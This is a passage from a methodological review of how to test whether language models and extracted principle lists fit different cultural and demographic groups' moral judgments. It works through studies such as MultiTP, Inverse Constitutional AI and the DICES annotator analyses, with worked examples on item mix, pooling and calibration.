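In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) built MultiTP, a text version of the test that covers the six attributes that concern the characters. They wrote 460 short dilemmas in English and used Google Translate to translate them into 106 other languages. They presented each dilemma with its options in both orders and made the model complete a sentence about whom the car "should save". The prompts didn't mention a country, so the test measures how well the model's default answers in each language fit human judgments.

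MultiTP describes people and models by six shares, each the share of decisions that spare one kind of character. The distance between a model's shares and people's can therefore run from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. The 19 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had average distances between 0.55 and 1.45, and Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest. Averaged over languages, it spared the young in 76% of cases, close to the human figure, but it spared women in 85%, far more often than people did.

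GPT-4o mini had the largest distance, which Jin and colleagues attribute mainly to its lack of variety. It spared humans over pets every time. The researchers also ran every model at a temperature of zero, which always selects the most likely output, so a model with only a mild preference may choose the same side in every dilemma.

Jin and colleagues present their results by country and cluster only as maps and charts, without ranking them, but they give scores for some languages. For Llama 3.1 70B, the distance was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The model did slightly better in Luxembourgish, at 0.37, than in any of these. For every model, the distance across the 107 languages was practically unrelated to the number of speakers.

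The language of the prompt clearly changed the models' answers, but the pattern did not resemble the human clusters. When Jin and colleagues grouped languages by Llama 3.1 70B's answers, English was in the same group as Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and Dutch was in the same group as Hausa and Maori.

Some of these changes may have nothing to do with culture. When two Llama 3 models answered reworded versions of the dilemmas in 14 languages, they gave the same verdict on at least four of five wordings only 76% of the time. Translation quality also varied. Human raters gave most of the translations they checked good scores, but the Polish one averaged 2.3 out of 5 and the Finnish one 2.7, each from a single rater.

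A more direct test would check whether a model's answers are closer to those of Japanese respondents when it is prompted in Japanese than in Portuguese, and repeat the comparison for every pair of country and language. MultiTP doesn't report this comparison.

### A model that seemed to prefer pets

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, stayed closer to the original experiment. They used the experiment's code to generate 6,500 dilemmas with all nine attributes, and its translations into ten languages. The models had to reply with "1" or "2" to choose an outcome. Five of the 12 models refused or gave unusable answers so often that the researchers dropped them. Across all 12, 38% of sessions in Arabic were unusable, compared with 1% in English.

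They measured fit by the root mean squared error, which is the distance above divided by √9 to give an average per attribute. Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest error, at 0.30. This was barely better than three small models that chose practically at random, which scored between 0.32 and 0.34 and did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller Llama 3 model. A model that chooses at random has no preferences, so its error is the typical size of the human effects.

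The same baseline can be converted to MultiTP's scale (a calculation that neither paper makes). A difference between shares is half the corresponding difference between effects, so a coin-flipping model would be at a distance of at most about

½ × √9 × 0.33 = 0.5.

This figure is an upper limit because it includes the three attributes that MultiTP leaves out. It also assumes that MultiTP converts human effects into shares by the usual formula. If it does, even Llama 3.1 70B, with 0.55, matched people no better than coin flips would have. Its answers look fairly human when averaged over all languages, but often not in a single language.

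The two studies also reached opposite conclusions about Llama 3 70B. In MultiTP, the model spared humans over pets in 94% of cases and the larger group in 83%. Vida and colleagues found that it preferred to spare pets, smaller groups, people of lower status and passengers, the reverse of what people prefer, and they called this behavior immoral.

A misunderstanding could also explain it. The models had to choose which outcome should happen, and a model that instead typed the number of the group to save would appear to have all its preferences reversed. Exactly reversing the human effects would double the error of a coin flip, giving 0.64 to 0.67, and the model's error was 0.67. This match doesn't prove that the model misread the task, but a tester could easily check by asking it directly whom the car should save.

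Vida and colleagues assigned each language to the cluster that contains most of the countries where it is official. None of the models reproduced the human clusters. Llama 3 70B favored the young and people of high status more when prompted in Eastern languages than in other languages, although participants in Eastern countries favor them less than participants elsewhere do. Gemini 1.0 Pro favored both groups less in Eastern languages, as expected, but the effect for age was very uncertain.

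Newer Moral Machine tests don't show which countries a model fits best. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes reasoning models and 10,000 dilemmas, but compares every model with a single set of effects from human responses worldwide. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) studies how a persona in the prompt affects the fit. No country-by-country test of current models seems to exist, so the results of both 2024 studies are mainly of historical interest.

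### From a language to a country to a person

Several problems would limit what a tester could conclude even if a model's answers in one language closely matched the effects measured in a country where people speak that language.

A language is often spoken in many countries. MultiTP assigns only English to Australia, Ghana and the United States, so a model's answers are the same for all three, and any difference in how well it fits them comes from differences in people's judgments. Vida and colleagues have only Spanish to represent the Southern cluster, and they count French as a Western language even though France is in the Southern cluster.

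The participants may not be typical of their countries either, since they had internet access and chose to play a game about car crashes. Awad and colleagues did find that the more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its Moral Machine preferences tended to differ too (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the differences between countries are partly real, but it doesn't show that any one country's effects are accurate.

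Estimates are noisier for countries with few participants. The smallest sample among the 130 countries had 101 participants. If each played one session with two dilemmas about age (an assumption), the estimated effect of age in that country would be based on about 200 decisions and have a margin of error of about ±0.12. The margin for the United States would be close to zero. A ranking of countries by fit could therefore put some countries with small samples at the top or bottom by chance.

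The clusters are circular as test groups, as "Choosing the judgments and the groups" explains. If a model has no preference between women and men, it will fit the Southern cluster worse on that attribute almost by definition. The cultural regions that *NLPositionality* took from the World Values Survey avoid this problem. Awad and colleagues did rule out differences in wording as an explanation for the clusters, by showing that the same clusters appeared among participants who looked only at the pictures.

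Finally, a country's effect can hide disagreement among its people, as a group's mean rating can. A hypothetical effect of 0.12 for sparing women could mean that every person spares women in 56% of dilemmas, or that 56% of people always spare women and 44% always spare men.

### Judgments collected in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides a check that doesn't involve car crashes. Its latest version covers 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026. One of its datasets, UniMoral, contains moral dilemmas in six languages. The study compares the models' answers with the majority judgment of raters in each language, using weighted F1, which calculates F1 for each possible answer and averages the results, giving more weight to more common answers.

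| Language | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The raters all judged dilemmas in their own language, so translation can't explain the advantage of English. On a Chinese dataset that the researchers translated into the other languages, the models scored highest in Russian (0.51) and slightly lower in English, Chinese and Spanish.

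The Hindi score looks too low to reflect only a difference in moral outlook. With two equally common answers, random guessing would score about 0.50, and giving the same answer to every dilemma would score 0.33. The models may have been unable to do the task in Hindi. A tester would need to know how often the models gave each answer, and how well the raters in each language agreed, before attributing the low score to a difference in moral outlook.

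UniMoral scores each judgment separately, while MultiTP scores only overall tendencies. This difference may explain why they appear to disagree about less widely spoken languages. MultiTP found no disadvantage for these languages, and Llama 3.1 70B's fit was slightly better in Hindi than in English. To do well on UniMoral, a model has to understand the details of every dilemma, but a model that understood little and answered at random would do fairly well on MultiTP.

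### An audit against the World Values Survey

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or leave a degree that one's parents chose. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The study then converted people's answers to related World Values Survey questions in ten countries to the same scale and compared them with the ratings.

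The advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The table shows each country's averages, calculated from the published tables, with gaps computed before rounding.

| Country | Survey score | Advice score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.1 | 3.9 | +1.9 |
| India | 2.2 | 3.0 | +0.8 |
| China | 2.5 | 3.7 | +1.2 |
| Russia | 2.8 | 4.0 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 3.2 | 4.1 | +0.9 |
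| South Korea | 3.3 | 3.9 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Germany | 3.5 | 4.2 | +0.7 |
| United States | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| Japan | 4.1 | 3.7 | −0.4 |

The audit describes the gap as largest for Nigeria and India, but in these figures China, Russia and Brazil have larger gaps than India. It also argues that the models reflect an outdated stereotype of Japan as a collectivist society. But Japan stands out because of its survey score, since the advice for Japan scored about the same as the advice for China and Mexico.

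The survey scores are the weakest part of the comparison. For the dilemma about an arranged marriage, the score comes from a survey question that the audit describes as measuring attitudes to divorce. Nigeria scores 1.00 and Japan 5.00. The audit describes these numbers as the ends of the response scale, but a national average can reach an end of the scale only if every respondent chooses that answer. The conversion probably set the lowest country to 1 and the highest to 5. If so, the scores show where a country stands relative to others, and subtracting them from ratings of a model's advice doesn't give a meaningful distance.

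The ratings of the advice have problems too. The judging models were given the person's country, which may have influenced their ratings, and those ratings correlated at only 0.58 between models. No humans checked the scores.

Comparisons between prompts are more reliable because the survey scores cancel out. The audit tested each country except the United States with a prompt in the local language, the same prompt with a sentence such as "I am from India", and an English prompt with that sentence. (Nigeria's prompts were all in English.) When the prompt named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist, Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's 0.09 points more individualist. None of these changes is clearly significant after correcting for three tests.

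Naming the country often made a larger difference. Adding it to the local-language prompt made the advice 0.53 points more collectivist for Mexico and 0.45 points more collectivist for China. It barely changed the advice for Germany, and made it 0.17 points more individualist for Brazil. A prompt in Spanish could come from Mexico, Spain or Argentina, so a tester who wants to measure steered fit to Mexico should name the country in addition to using Spanish.

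## Testing principles extracted from people's judgments

When a prompted model fits one group worse than another, a tester can see the wrong verdicts but not the rule behind them. Extracting principles from people's judgments puts the rule into words, so the tester can read it, change it, and check whether another group's judgments would have led to a different rule.

### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

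Constitutional AI trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with people's choices between two chatbot replies and search for the short list of principles that best reproduces those choices:

1. Generate candidates. A language model sees a pair of replies and the person's choice, and proposes rules that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
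2. Cluster them. A second model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the k-means algorithm sorts similar rules into clusters.
3. Remove duplicates. The method keeps one random rule from each cluster.
4. Test each rule. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers "first reply", "second reply" or "not relevant".
5. Keep the best. The method drops rules that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, ranks the others by their number of right answers minus wrong answers, and keeps the top few, usually five.

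A language model receives the finished list and a pair of replies, then picks one of the replies. The list's accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model picks the reply that the person chose.

Moral judgments usually concern one act at a time, so a tester has to adapt the method. The tester can pair an act that a rater called wrong with one the same rater accepted, or take a single act and record whether each principle implies that it is wrong, implies that it is acceptable, or isn't relevant.

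### How well the lists reproduce people's choices

Findeis and colleagues ran their main test with human choices on AlpacaEval, a set of replies to everyday instructions. They extracted principles from 65 pairs of replies and tested them on 65 other pairs, using the majority choice of four people as the standard. They also reversed all the choices to see whether a list of principles could make a model follow preferences opposed to its own. GPT-4o wrote all the lists in the table.

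| Choices to reproduce | Model applying the list | With the list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choices | GPT-4o | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Majority choices | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.4% | 64.9% |
| Reversed choices | GPT-4o | 66.4% | 26.9% |
| Reversed choices | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.5% | 35.9% |

On the majority choices, GPT-4o did better without any principles, so its 68.5% with the list is no evidence that the list captured what people wanted. The reversed choices are more informative, because the list raised accuracy on them by almost 40 points. In a larger version of that test, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, GPT-4o scored 61.5% with a list and 33.8% without.

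These models are now old, but newer ones give similar results. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three datasets of chatbot preferences with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy on held-out choices averaged 64.5%. A refined version, which discards weak candidates early and rewrites mediocre ones based on where they fail, reached 65.5%.

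### Separate lists for users and groups

Findeis and colleagues also extracted separate lists for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and for two groups in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. Each PRISM group consisted of people born in one region of the world. GPT-4o applied all the lists.

| Choices made by | Number of choices | Own list | The other's list | No list |
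|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 94.4% | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Group A | 30 | 77.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 80 | 61.5% | 37.9% | 57.1% |

Each user's own list did best, but it had an unfair advantage because Findeis and colleagues had so few choices that they scored each list on the same ones they had extracted it from. The differences between the users are also tiny. On average, User B's own list reproduced half a choice more than no list did.

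Experiments by Clifford and colleagues suggest how large this advantage can be. When they predicted each choice by a majority vote of the principles, accuracy was 69.5% on the choices used to build the list and 60.7% on held-out choices. When a language model used the whole list to predict choices, the drop was smaller, from 66.4% to 64.5%. Those lists came from much larger samples than 12 or 30 choices, so the drop for a single user could be larger.

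The two PRISM groups also judged different pairs. Findeis and colleagues took only pairs in which a member of group A had preferred a reply by the chatbot Mistral-7b, or a member of group B had rejected a reply by Llama-2-7b. Group A's lists mostly contained principles favoring concise replies, and group B's often contained principles favoring more detail. This difference may reflect the two chatbots' styles as much as the groups' preferences, since anyone who preferred Mistral-7b in those 30 pairs would have produced much the same list. The lists can provide possible explanations for preferences that were already known, which is what the researchers wanted, but they don't show that the two groups would judge the same replies differently.

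### Why pooled principles favor the majority

The method's accuracy depends mainly on testing and ranking the candidate principles. When Findeis and colleagues selected principles at random instead, GPT-4o's accuracy on the reversed choices fell from 66% to 41%. But ranking also favors the majority, because principles rank higher when they reproduce more of the pooled choices.

Here is an invented example with 900 judgments from group A and 100 from group B. Both principles apply to every item.

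| Principle | Right for A | Right for B | Right minus wrong, A | Right minus wrong, B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55% | 40% | +90 | −20 | +70 |
| Y | 45% | 80% | −90 | +60 | −30 |

The method keeps principle X and drops principle Y, although Y describes group B's judgments far better than X describes either group's. If both groups counted equally, Y would be right 62.5% of the time and X 47.5%, so the method would keep Y and drop X.

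With a 90 to 10 split, even a principle that matches every one of group B's judgments has a positive pooled score only if it also matches more than 44.4% of group A's:

0.9 × (2p − 1) + 0.1 × 1 > 0, so p > 0.444,

where p is the share of group A's judgments that the principle matches. Some versions are stricter. In one of their set-ups, Clifford and colleagues discarded every candidate with an accuracy below 55%. With the same 90 to 10 split, a principle that was perfect for group B would then also have to match at least half of group A's judgments.

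A minority's principles can also disappear before the ranking. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Preferences* that k-means clustering needs a fixed number of clusters and groups unrelated principles together if that number is too small. The method then keeps one principle at random from each cluster, and in a mixed cluster that principle will usually come from the larger group.

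Bell and colleagues try to prevent this when they extract principles from people's written statements about how AI should behave. They use "proportionally fair" clustering, which is meant to keep smaller value groups represented, and allow clusters of as few as three statements. But they then rank the resulting principles by how central they are among all the statements, as a rough sign of consensus, which could exclude a minority's principles at the last step. In their survey, people preferred the final list to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, but that doesn't show that the list predicts every group's judgments well.

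### Scoring every list on every group

A direct test of whether pooling harms a group compares the pooled list with the group's own:

1. Collect judgments of the same items from both groups, and hold out some of the items for testing.
2. Extract one list from group A's judgments, one from group B's, and one from the pool. Use the same number of judgments for each list, so that the pooled list doesn't gain from having more data.
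3. Have the same model apply all three lists to the held-out items.
4. Score each list against each group's held-out judgments.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and average the results.

Suppose the results are as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| Principles extracted from | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72% | 61% |
| Group B | 63% | 67% |
| The pool | 71% | 62% |

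The pooled list works almost as well for group A as its own list, but for group B it is almost as bad as group A's list. Pooling lowers group B's score by five points and group A's by one. This explains only part of the gap between the groups, which is nine points with the pooled list and still five when each group has its own. The highest achievable score may be lower for group B, or the model may apply group B's principles badly.

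Some of group B's five-point gain may also come from individual members' habits rather than from what the members have in common. If the same people supply the judgments for extraction and for testing, their list can pick up habits such as one member's dislike of swearing, so any set of people would gain something from its own list. To measure that gain, the tester draws random groups of group B's size from the whole panel, extracts a list from each, and compares it with the pooled list on that random group's held-out judgments. If random groups gain one point on average, about four of group B's five points come from what its members have in common.

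With a few hundred random groups, the tester can also see how often chance produces a gain of five points or more. Findeis and colleagues estimate that one AlpacaEval run costs about $2.20, so 200 random groups would cost roughly $440. Another option is to test each list of principles on new raters as well as new items. A list then can't score better by capturing the habits of the particular raters it was extracted from, and random groups should gain nothing on average.

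The repetition in step 5 matters because the lists differ from run to run. GPT-4o's accuracy on AlpacaEval's majority choices had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over six runs, each with newly drawn pairs. If two lists' scores vary that much independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as group B's loss. Averaging 20 runs of each list would reduce that standard deviation to about 1 point.

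No published study seems to have run this test on moral judgments. Findeis and colleagues extracted lists of principles for groups, but from preferences between chatbot replies and without held-out data. Clifford and colleagues held out data but averaged over everyone. The 350-item DICES set would be a reasonable place to start, although its groups are so small that only a large loss of accuracy from pooling would be distinguishable from the results for random groups.

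### Wrong principles, wrong weights or the model's own reading

If the pooled list does badly for group B, there are three possible reasons, and each needs a different check. The list may contain the wrong principles, it may give the right principles the wrong weights, or the model may apply a good list differently than group B would.

Some extracted principles are likely to be wrong, because it is rarely clear from a choice why someone made it. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbots politely ask what this means, and a rater prefers the longer reply. A language model might extract the principle that people want detail. The rater's explanation was that the shorter reply seemed dismissive, since it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Both principles predict this choice, but they predict different choices when the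 longer reply is the ruder one. A tester can ask some members of each group for their reasons and check whether those reasons appear among the extracted principles.

Knowing people's reasons also guards against reading too much into a list of principles extracted from their judgments. Findeis and colleagues warn that very different lists can reproduce the same data equally well, and that someone could pick the least flattering list to disparage a demographic group.

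Weights matter when principles conflict. Say that two groups both believe in keeping promises and in preventing harm. In 60 of 100 invented dilemmas, the two principles point the same way, and both groups follow them 90% of the time. In the other 40 they conflict. Group A chooses to prevent harm in 80% of these, while group B keeps the promise in 75%. A predictor that always puts harm first has an accuracy of

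Group A: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 80% = 86%

Group B: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 25% = 64%.

Both groups would accept every principle on the list, yet the predictor's fit differs by 22 points between them. A flat list doesn't rank its principles, so whatever applies the list has to decide which ones take priority. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model reading the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles on only 73% of pairs, or 78% with the refined principles.

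To check the weights, a tester can keep the list of principles and their votes fixed and fit new weights to group B's training judgments. If accuracy on group B's held-out judgments rises, the old weights caused at least some of the errors on that group. A weighted sum of the votes suits this test better than a small decision tree because it can represent a majority vote with only one weight per principle. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d − 1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote of d principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

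Models also apply the same principle differently. When two models in Clifford and colleagues' study both labeled a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which reply it favored 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task, so random variation explains much of the disagreement between models, but not all of it. A tester can ask members of group B to apply a principle such as "don't be cruel" to a few dozen items and compare their answers with the model's. If they count teasing as cruel and the model doesn't, rewording the principle may bring the model's answers closer to theirs.

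This problem is probably worst for groups whose judgments run against the model's own. In the AlpacaEval test with reversed choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same lists as GPT-4o but barely followed them. With one list, GPT-4o scored 70% and Claude 3 Opus scored 59%. A group with unusual views could therefore get bad predictions even from a good list. Scoring the model on each group without a list shows how much of its accuracy comes from its default fit. If that score were 60% for group B in the invented table, the pooled principles would add only two points.

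### Descriptions of individual raters

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a short description of each rater's values, instead of one list per group. The model based each description on some of that person's ratings. A second model, trained on data from other raters, then used the description to predict the person's remaining ratings.

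The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a rater improved the predictions. The best descriptions of raters preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarized. These descriptions also improved predictions more than demographic traits did, except on OpinionQA, where the traits include political affiliation, a strong predictor.

The study then sorted raters into clusters, each with one shared description. On DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information, and eight worked about as well as giving each rater their own description. These clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. They could serve as value subgroups in the cross-group test, but a tester would have to form them from items not used for scoring.

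One of the datasets, ValuePrism, consists of moral judgments, and descriptions improved predictions there too. But its roughly 4,500 "raters" appear to be single values rather than people. The published scores also average over all raters, so they don't show which people the descriptions fit badly.

### Rules inferred for the DICES raters

Raters' rules can also come from a statistical model instead of a language model's guesses about their reasons. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* calls its version an "annotator policy model" and builds it in three steps:

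1. GPT-4o lists concepts that bear on safety, such as weapons or false claims. For DICES, the list also covers conduct, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject.
2. A language model marks which of these concepts each conversation contains.
3. An algorithm looks for the combinations of concepts that best predict one rater's "unsafe" labels.

The result is a set of rules such as "unsafe if the conversation mentions a weapon, or if it contains a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject" (an invented example). Another version gives each concept a weight instead:

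probability of "unsafe" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + Σ w × x)),

where x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, w is the concept's weight, b is a constant, and Σ adds up over the concepts. No weight can be negative. In both versions, concepts can therefore only count against a conversation, and one that triggers nothing is "safe".

The researchers validated the method mostly on language models that labeled two other safety datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. The abstract gives an accuracy above 80%, but the weighted version exceeded 80% for only three of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest was 73%. The version with rules found between 47% and 78% of the "unsafe" labels, so it would miss many of the objections that a group-by-group test is meant to detect.

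Two further checks went better. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. They also had GPT-4o edit texts to remove whatever the fitted model had flagged. In most cases, the labeling model then gave the edited text the label that the fitted model predicted, which suggests that the method often finds concepts that influence the labels. Sometimes, though, the edit only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

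For DICES, the study took the majority verdict within each group of raters, fitted a set of rules to it, and looked for rules that one group had and another lacked. Millennials had a rule against replies that are kind but change the subject after a false claim. It applied to a conversation in which a user insists that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responds warmly, then asks about Mount Everest. Raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept that reply. College-educated raters had a rule that applied to a chatbot's advice to drink tea for a cough, which less educated raters considered safe.

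These examples are weak evidence of different moral outlooks. Both concern misinformation or health advice, and each comes from a single conversation. With so many possible combinations of concepts and only 350 conversations, the algorithm would probably find different rules for almost any two sets of raters.

The study checks whether the distinctive rules explain disagreements between groups. Among the conversations that group A calls unsafe and group B calls safe, it calculates the share flagged by a rule unique to group A but not by any shared rule. The distinctive rules often explained these disagreements, but less so for White raters, whose rules often redescribed conversations that both groups considered unsafe. The calculation appears to use the same conversations the rules were fitted to, so it can't show whether they would work on new ones. Repeating the analysis with random groups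 of the same sizes would show how much of the result could be due to chance.

The researchers also compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the majority verdict of all 123 raters. Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A predictor trained on majority labels would learn to call those conversations safe. The distinctive rules explained the fewest of these disagreements for Generation Z, college graduates, women and White raters. According to the study, these groups are in the majority for their trait, so the overall verdict already reflects their views. That can't explain the result for women, because the panel had 62 women and 61 men (calculated from the published counts).

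To stop majority vote from suppressing these views, the study proposes adding the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's. Since rules can only change "safe" to "unsafe", the combined predictor would flag everything that any group's added rules flag. It would fit some groups better but would fit raters who object less than the majority does, such as the White men in DICES, less well.

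## Explaining a gap and deciding what to do about it

Changing a predictor to fit one group better can make it fit another worse. In DICES, for example, adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's would do this. So a tester should find out what caused a gap before anyone tries to close it. Sometimes the test itself causes the gap, in which case changing the predictor won't help.

### Easy items and hard items

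Suppose a predictor matches 90% of judgments on easy items and 60% on hard ones, whoever the rater is (all the numbers here are invented). Easy items made up 80% of the items group A judged, but only 30% of those group B judged.

Group A: 0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 60% = 84%

Group B: 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%

The gap is 15 points, although the predictor works equally well for both groups on each type of item. If 55% of each group's items were easy, both groups would score 76.5%.

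A permutation test wouldn't reveal the problem. With enough raters, it would give a very small p-value, because the gap would recur if new raters received items in the same way.

This can happen whenever groups judge different items, as the regions in *NLPositionality* apparently did. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on ratings that 5,002 people in the United States gave to toxic comments. The model's F1, averaged over the two possible answers, was 68% for men and 62% for women. The researchers warn against comparing such figures across groups, because people from different groups mostly rated different comments.

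### One racial gap in five datasets

*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* tested whether gaps recur across datasets. It compared the default answers of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 219,359 ratings of offensive or hateful language from five datasets. The published version added Solar, a small open model. All three models predate 2025. The table shows GPT-4o mini's correlation with each group's average ratings.

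| Dataset | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| NLPositionality (hate speech) | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Only the gap between Black and White raters appeared in all five datasets. The models fit women slightly better in four datasets and men slightly better in the fifth. In three of the five, this difference was small enough to be chance. When the study used each group's majority label instead of its average, the racial gap was generally smaller, and for Gemini it reversed slightly in one dataset.

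Attenuation, the lowering of correlations by noisy ratings, may explain part of the racial gap. Black raters were a minority in every dataset, so their averages were noisier, which biases all five gaps in the same direction. POPQUORN has about eight ratings per comment, roughly six from White raters and one from a Black rater. If a single rater's reliability were 0.3 (an invented figure) and the model fit both groups equally well, a correlation of 0.67 with the average of six White raters would imply one of 0.43 with a single Black rater. The measured correlation was 0.42. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect of noise, because comments without a Black rater are excluded and the rest average more than one. Even so, noise could account for much of the gap in POPQUORN.

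The study also ran a regression on individual ratings, which avoids this problem. It asked what predicts whether a model gives exactly the same label as a rater, which happened about 60% of the time. With only race, gender and dataset as predictors, the pseudo-R² (a rough counterpart of the share of variance explained) was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers added three other factors:

- difficulty: how varied the labels of a text are
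- sensitivity: how offensive a rater finds a text compared with its other raters
- within-group agreement: how close a rater's label is to the average for their race or gender.

The larger regression also included the rater's own label, which had the largest coefficient, so the three factors don't account for all of the increase.

The increase shows that matches depend far more on the added factors than on race or gender. But a factor can explain most of the variation in matches without explaining the gap between two groups. The coefficient for Black raters went from −0.071 to −0.118, whereas it would have moved toward zero if the added factors had explained the racial gap. If the model matches a White rater 60% of the time, these coefficients imply that it matches a Black rater about 58% and 57% of the time, respectively (calculated from the published coefficients). The growth itself means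 little, because coefficients in this kind of regression tend to grow when strong predictors are added.

In the regression, the models also match men slightly more often than women, whereas the correlations are higher for women in four of the five datasets. The models fit men better in the fifth dataset, which supplies half of all the ratings.

### What to adjust for

Adjusting for raters' sensitivity raises a harder problem than adjusting for the mix of items. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of group A and 70% of group B are strict raters, and that a predictor matches 80% of lenient raters' judgments and 60% of strict raters' judgments.

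Group A: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 60% = 74%

Group B: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 60% = 66%

The gap disappears if the tester compares only equally strict people, just as it did with the easy and hard items. But the tester gave group B harder items, whereas the strictness may come from the group itself. If group B's members object to more because they hold a stricter morality, adjusting for strictness removes the difference that the test was meant to find.

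Sometimes one group's ratings are stricter because of how the study collected them. The study may have recruited that group through a campaign against online abuse. The tester can check whether this explains the strictness by recruiting a second panel in a different way. Or the group may choose higher numbers on any scale. To check this, the tester can ask for ratings with no moral content, such as how formal a text is, and see whether the group gives higher numbers there too.

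Adjusting for difficulty can go wrong in the same way. If everyone in group A accepts an act and everyone in group B condemns it, the pooled labels are as varied as possible and the item counts as very difficult, though neither group found it difficult. Measuring the spread of labels within each group avoids this. Within-group agreement is the most awkward of the three because it is calculated from the same labels the model is meant to predict.

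It's safest to report the unadjusted gap first, then each adjusted gap with the reason for adjusting. Adjusting for something the tester did, such as assigning the items, corrects the test. If the adjustment is for the raters' beliefs, it instead estimates how well the predictor would fit group B if its members thought more like group A.

### When equal scores mislead

Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor, tested on plentiful and representative data, will usually perform differently for different groups. They use causal diagrams to classify the reasons, and two of their cases apply easily to moral judgments.

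In *covariate shift*, the groups judge different items by the same standard, as in the example of easy and hard items. A rater's group then adds no useful information beyond the item itself. In *outcome shift*, the groups judge the same items differently. Including the rater's group should then improve predictions, but accuracy can remain unequal because one group may be more divided than the other. Giving everyone the same items rules out covariate shift, so a gap larger than chance would explain must come from the judgments or the predictor.

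Equal scores can also hide a problem. If a predictor scores 60% for two groups, but the highest achievable scores are 62% for the first and 90% for the second (invented figures), it does nearly as well as possible for the first group but falls 30 points short for the second.

Calibration is a second check. When a predictor outputs "70% of this group will call the act wrong", about 70% should do so, whichever group it is. The best predictor for each group always passes this check, but a useless one can pass too. If a group calls 30% of all acts wrong, a predictor that outputs 30% for every act is perfectly calibrated.

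To find out whether item mix explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group with the whole panel after reweighting the panel's items to match the group's:

difference = group's score − Σ(share of the group's items that are of type v × panel's accuracy on type v),

where Σ adds up over the types of item. In the first example, the panel's reweighted score for group B is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 60% = 69%. Group B's own score is also 69%, so the difference is zero.

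The comparison can understate a real problem. If the predictor in the example instead matched only 50% of group B's judgments on hard items, group B's score would fall to 62%. With equal numbers of judgments from each group, the panel's accuracy on hard items would be (20 × 60% + 70 × 50%) ÷ 90 = 52.2%, and its reweighted score would be 63.6%. The difference would be only 1.6 points, even though the predictor is 10 points less accurate for group B than for group A on hard items. This happens because group B supplied most of the hard-item judgments, so the method largely compares the group with itself. Comparing the two groups directly on hard items shows the full 10-point gap.

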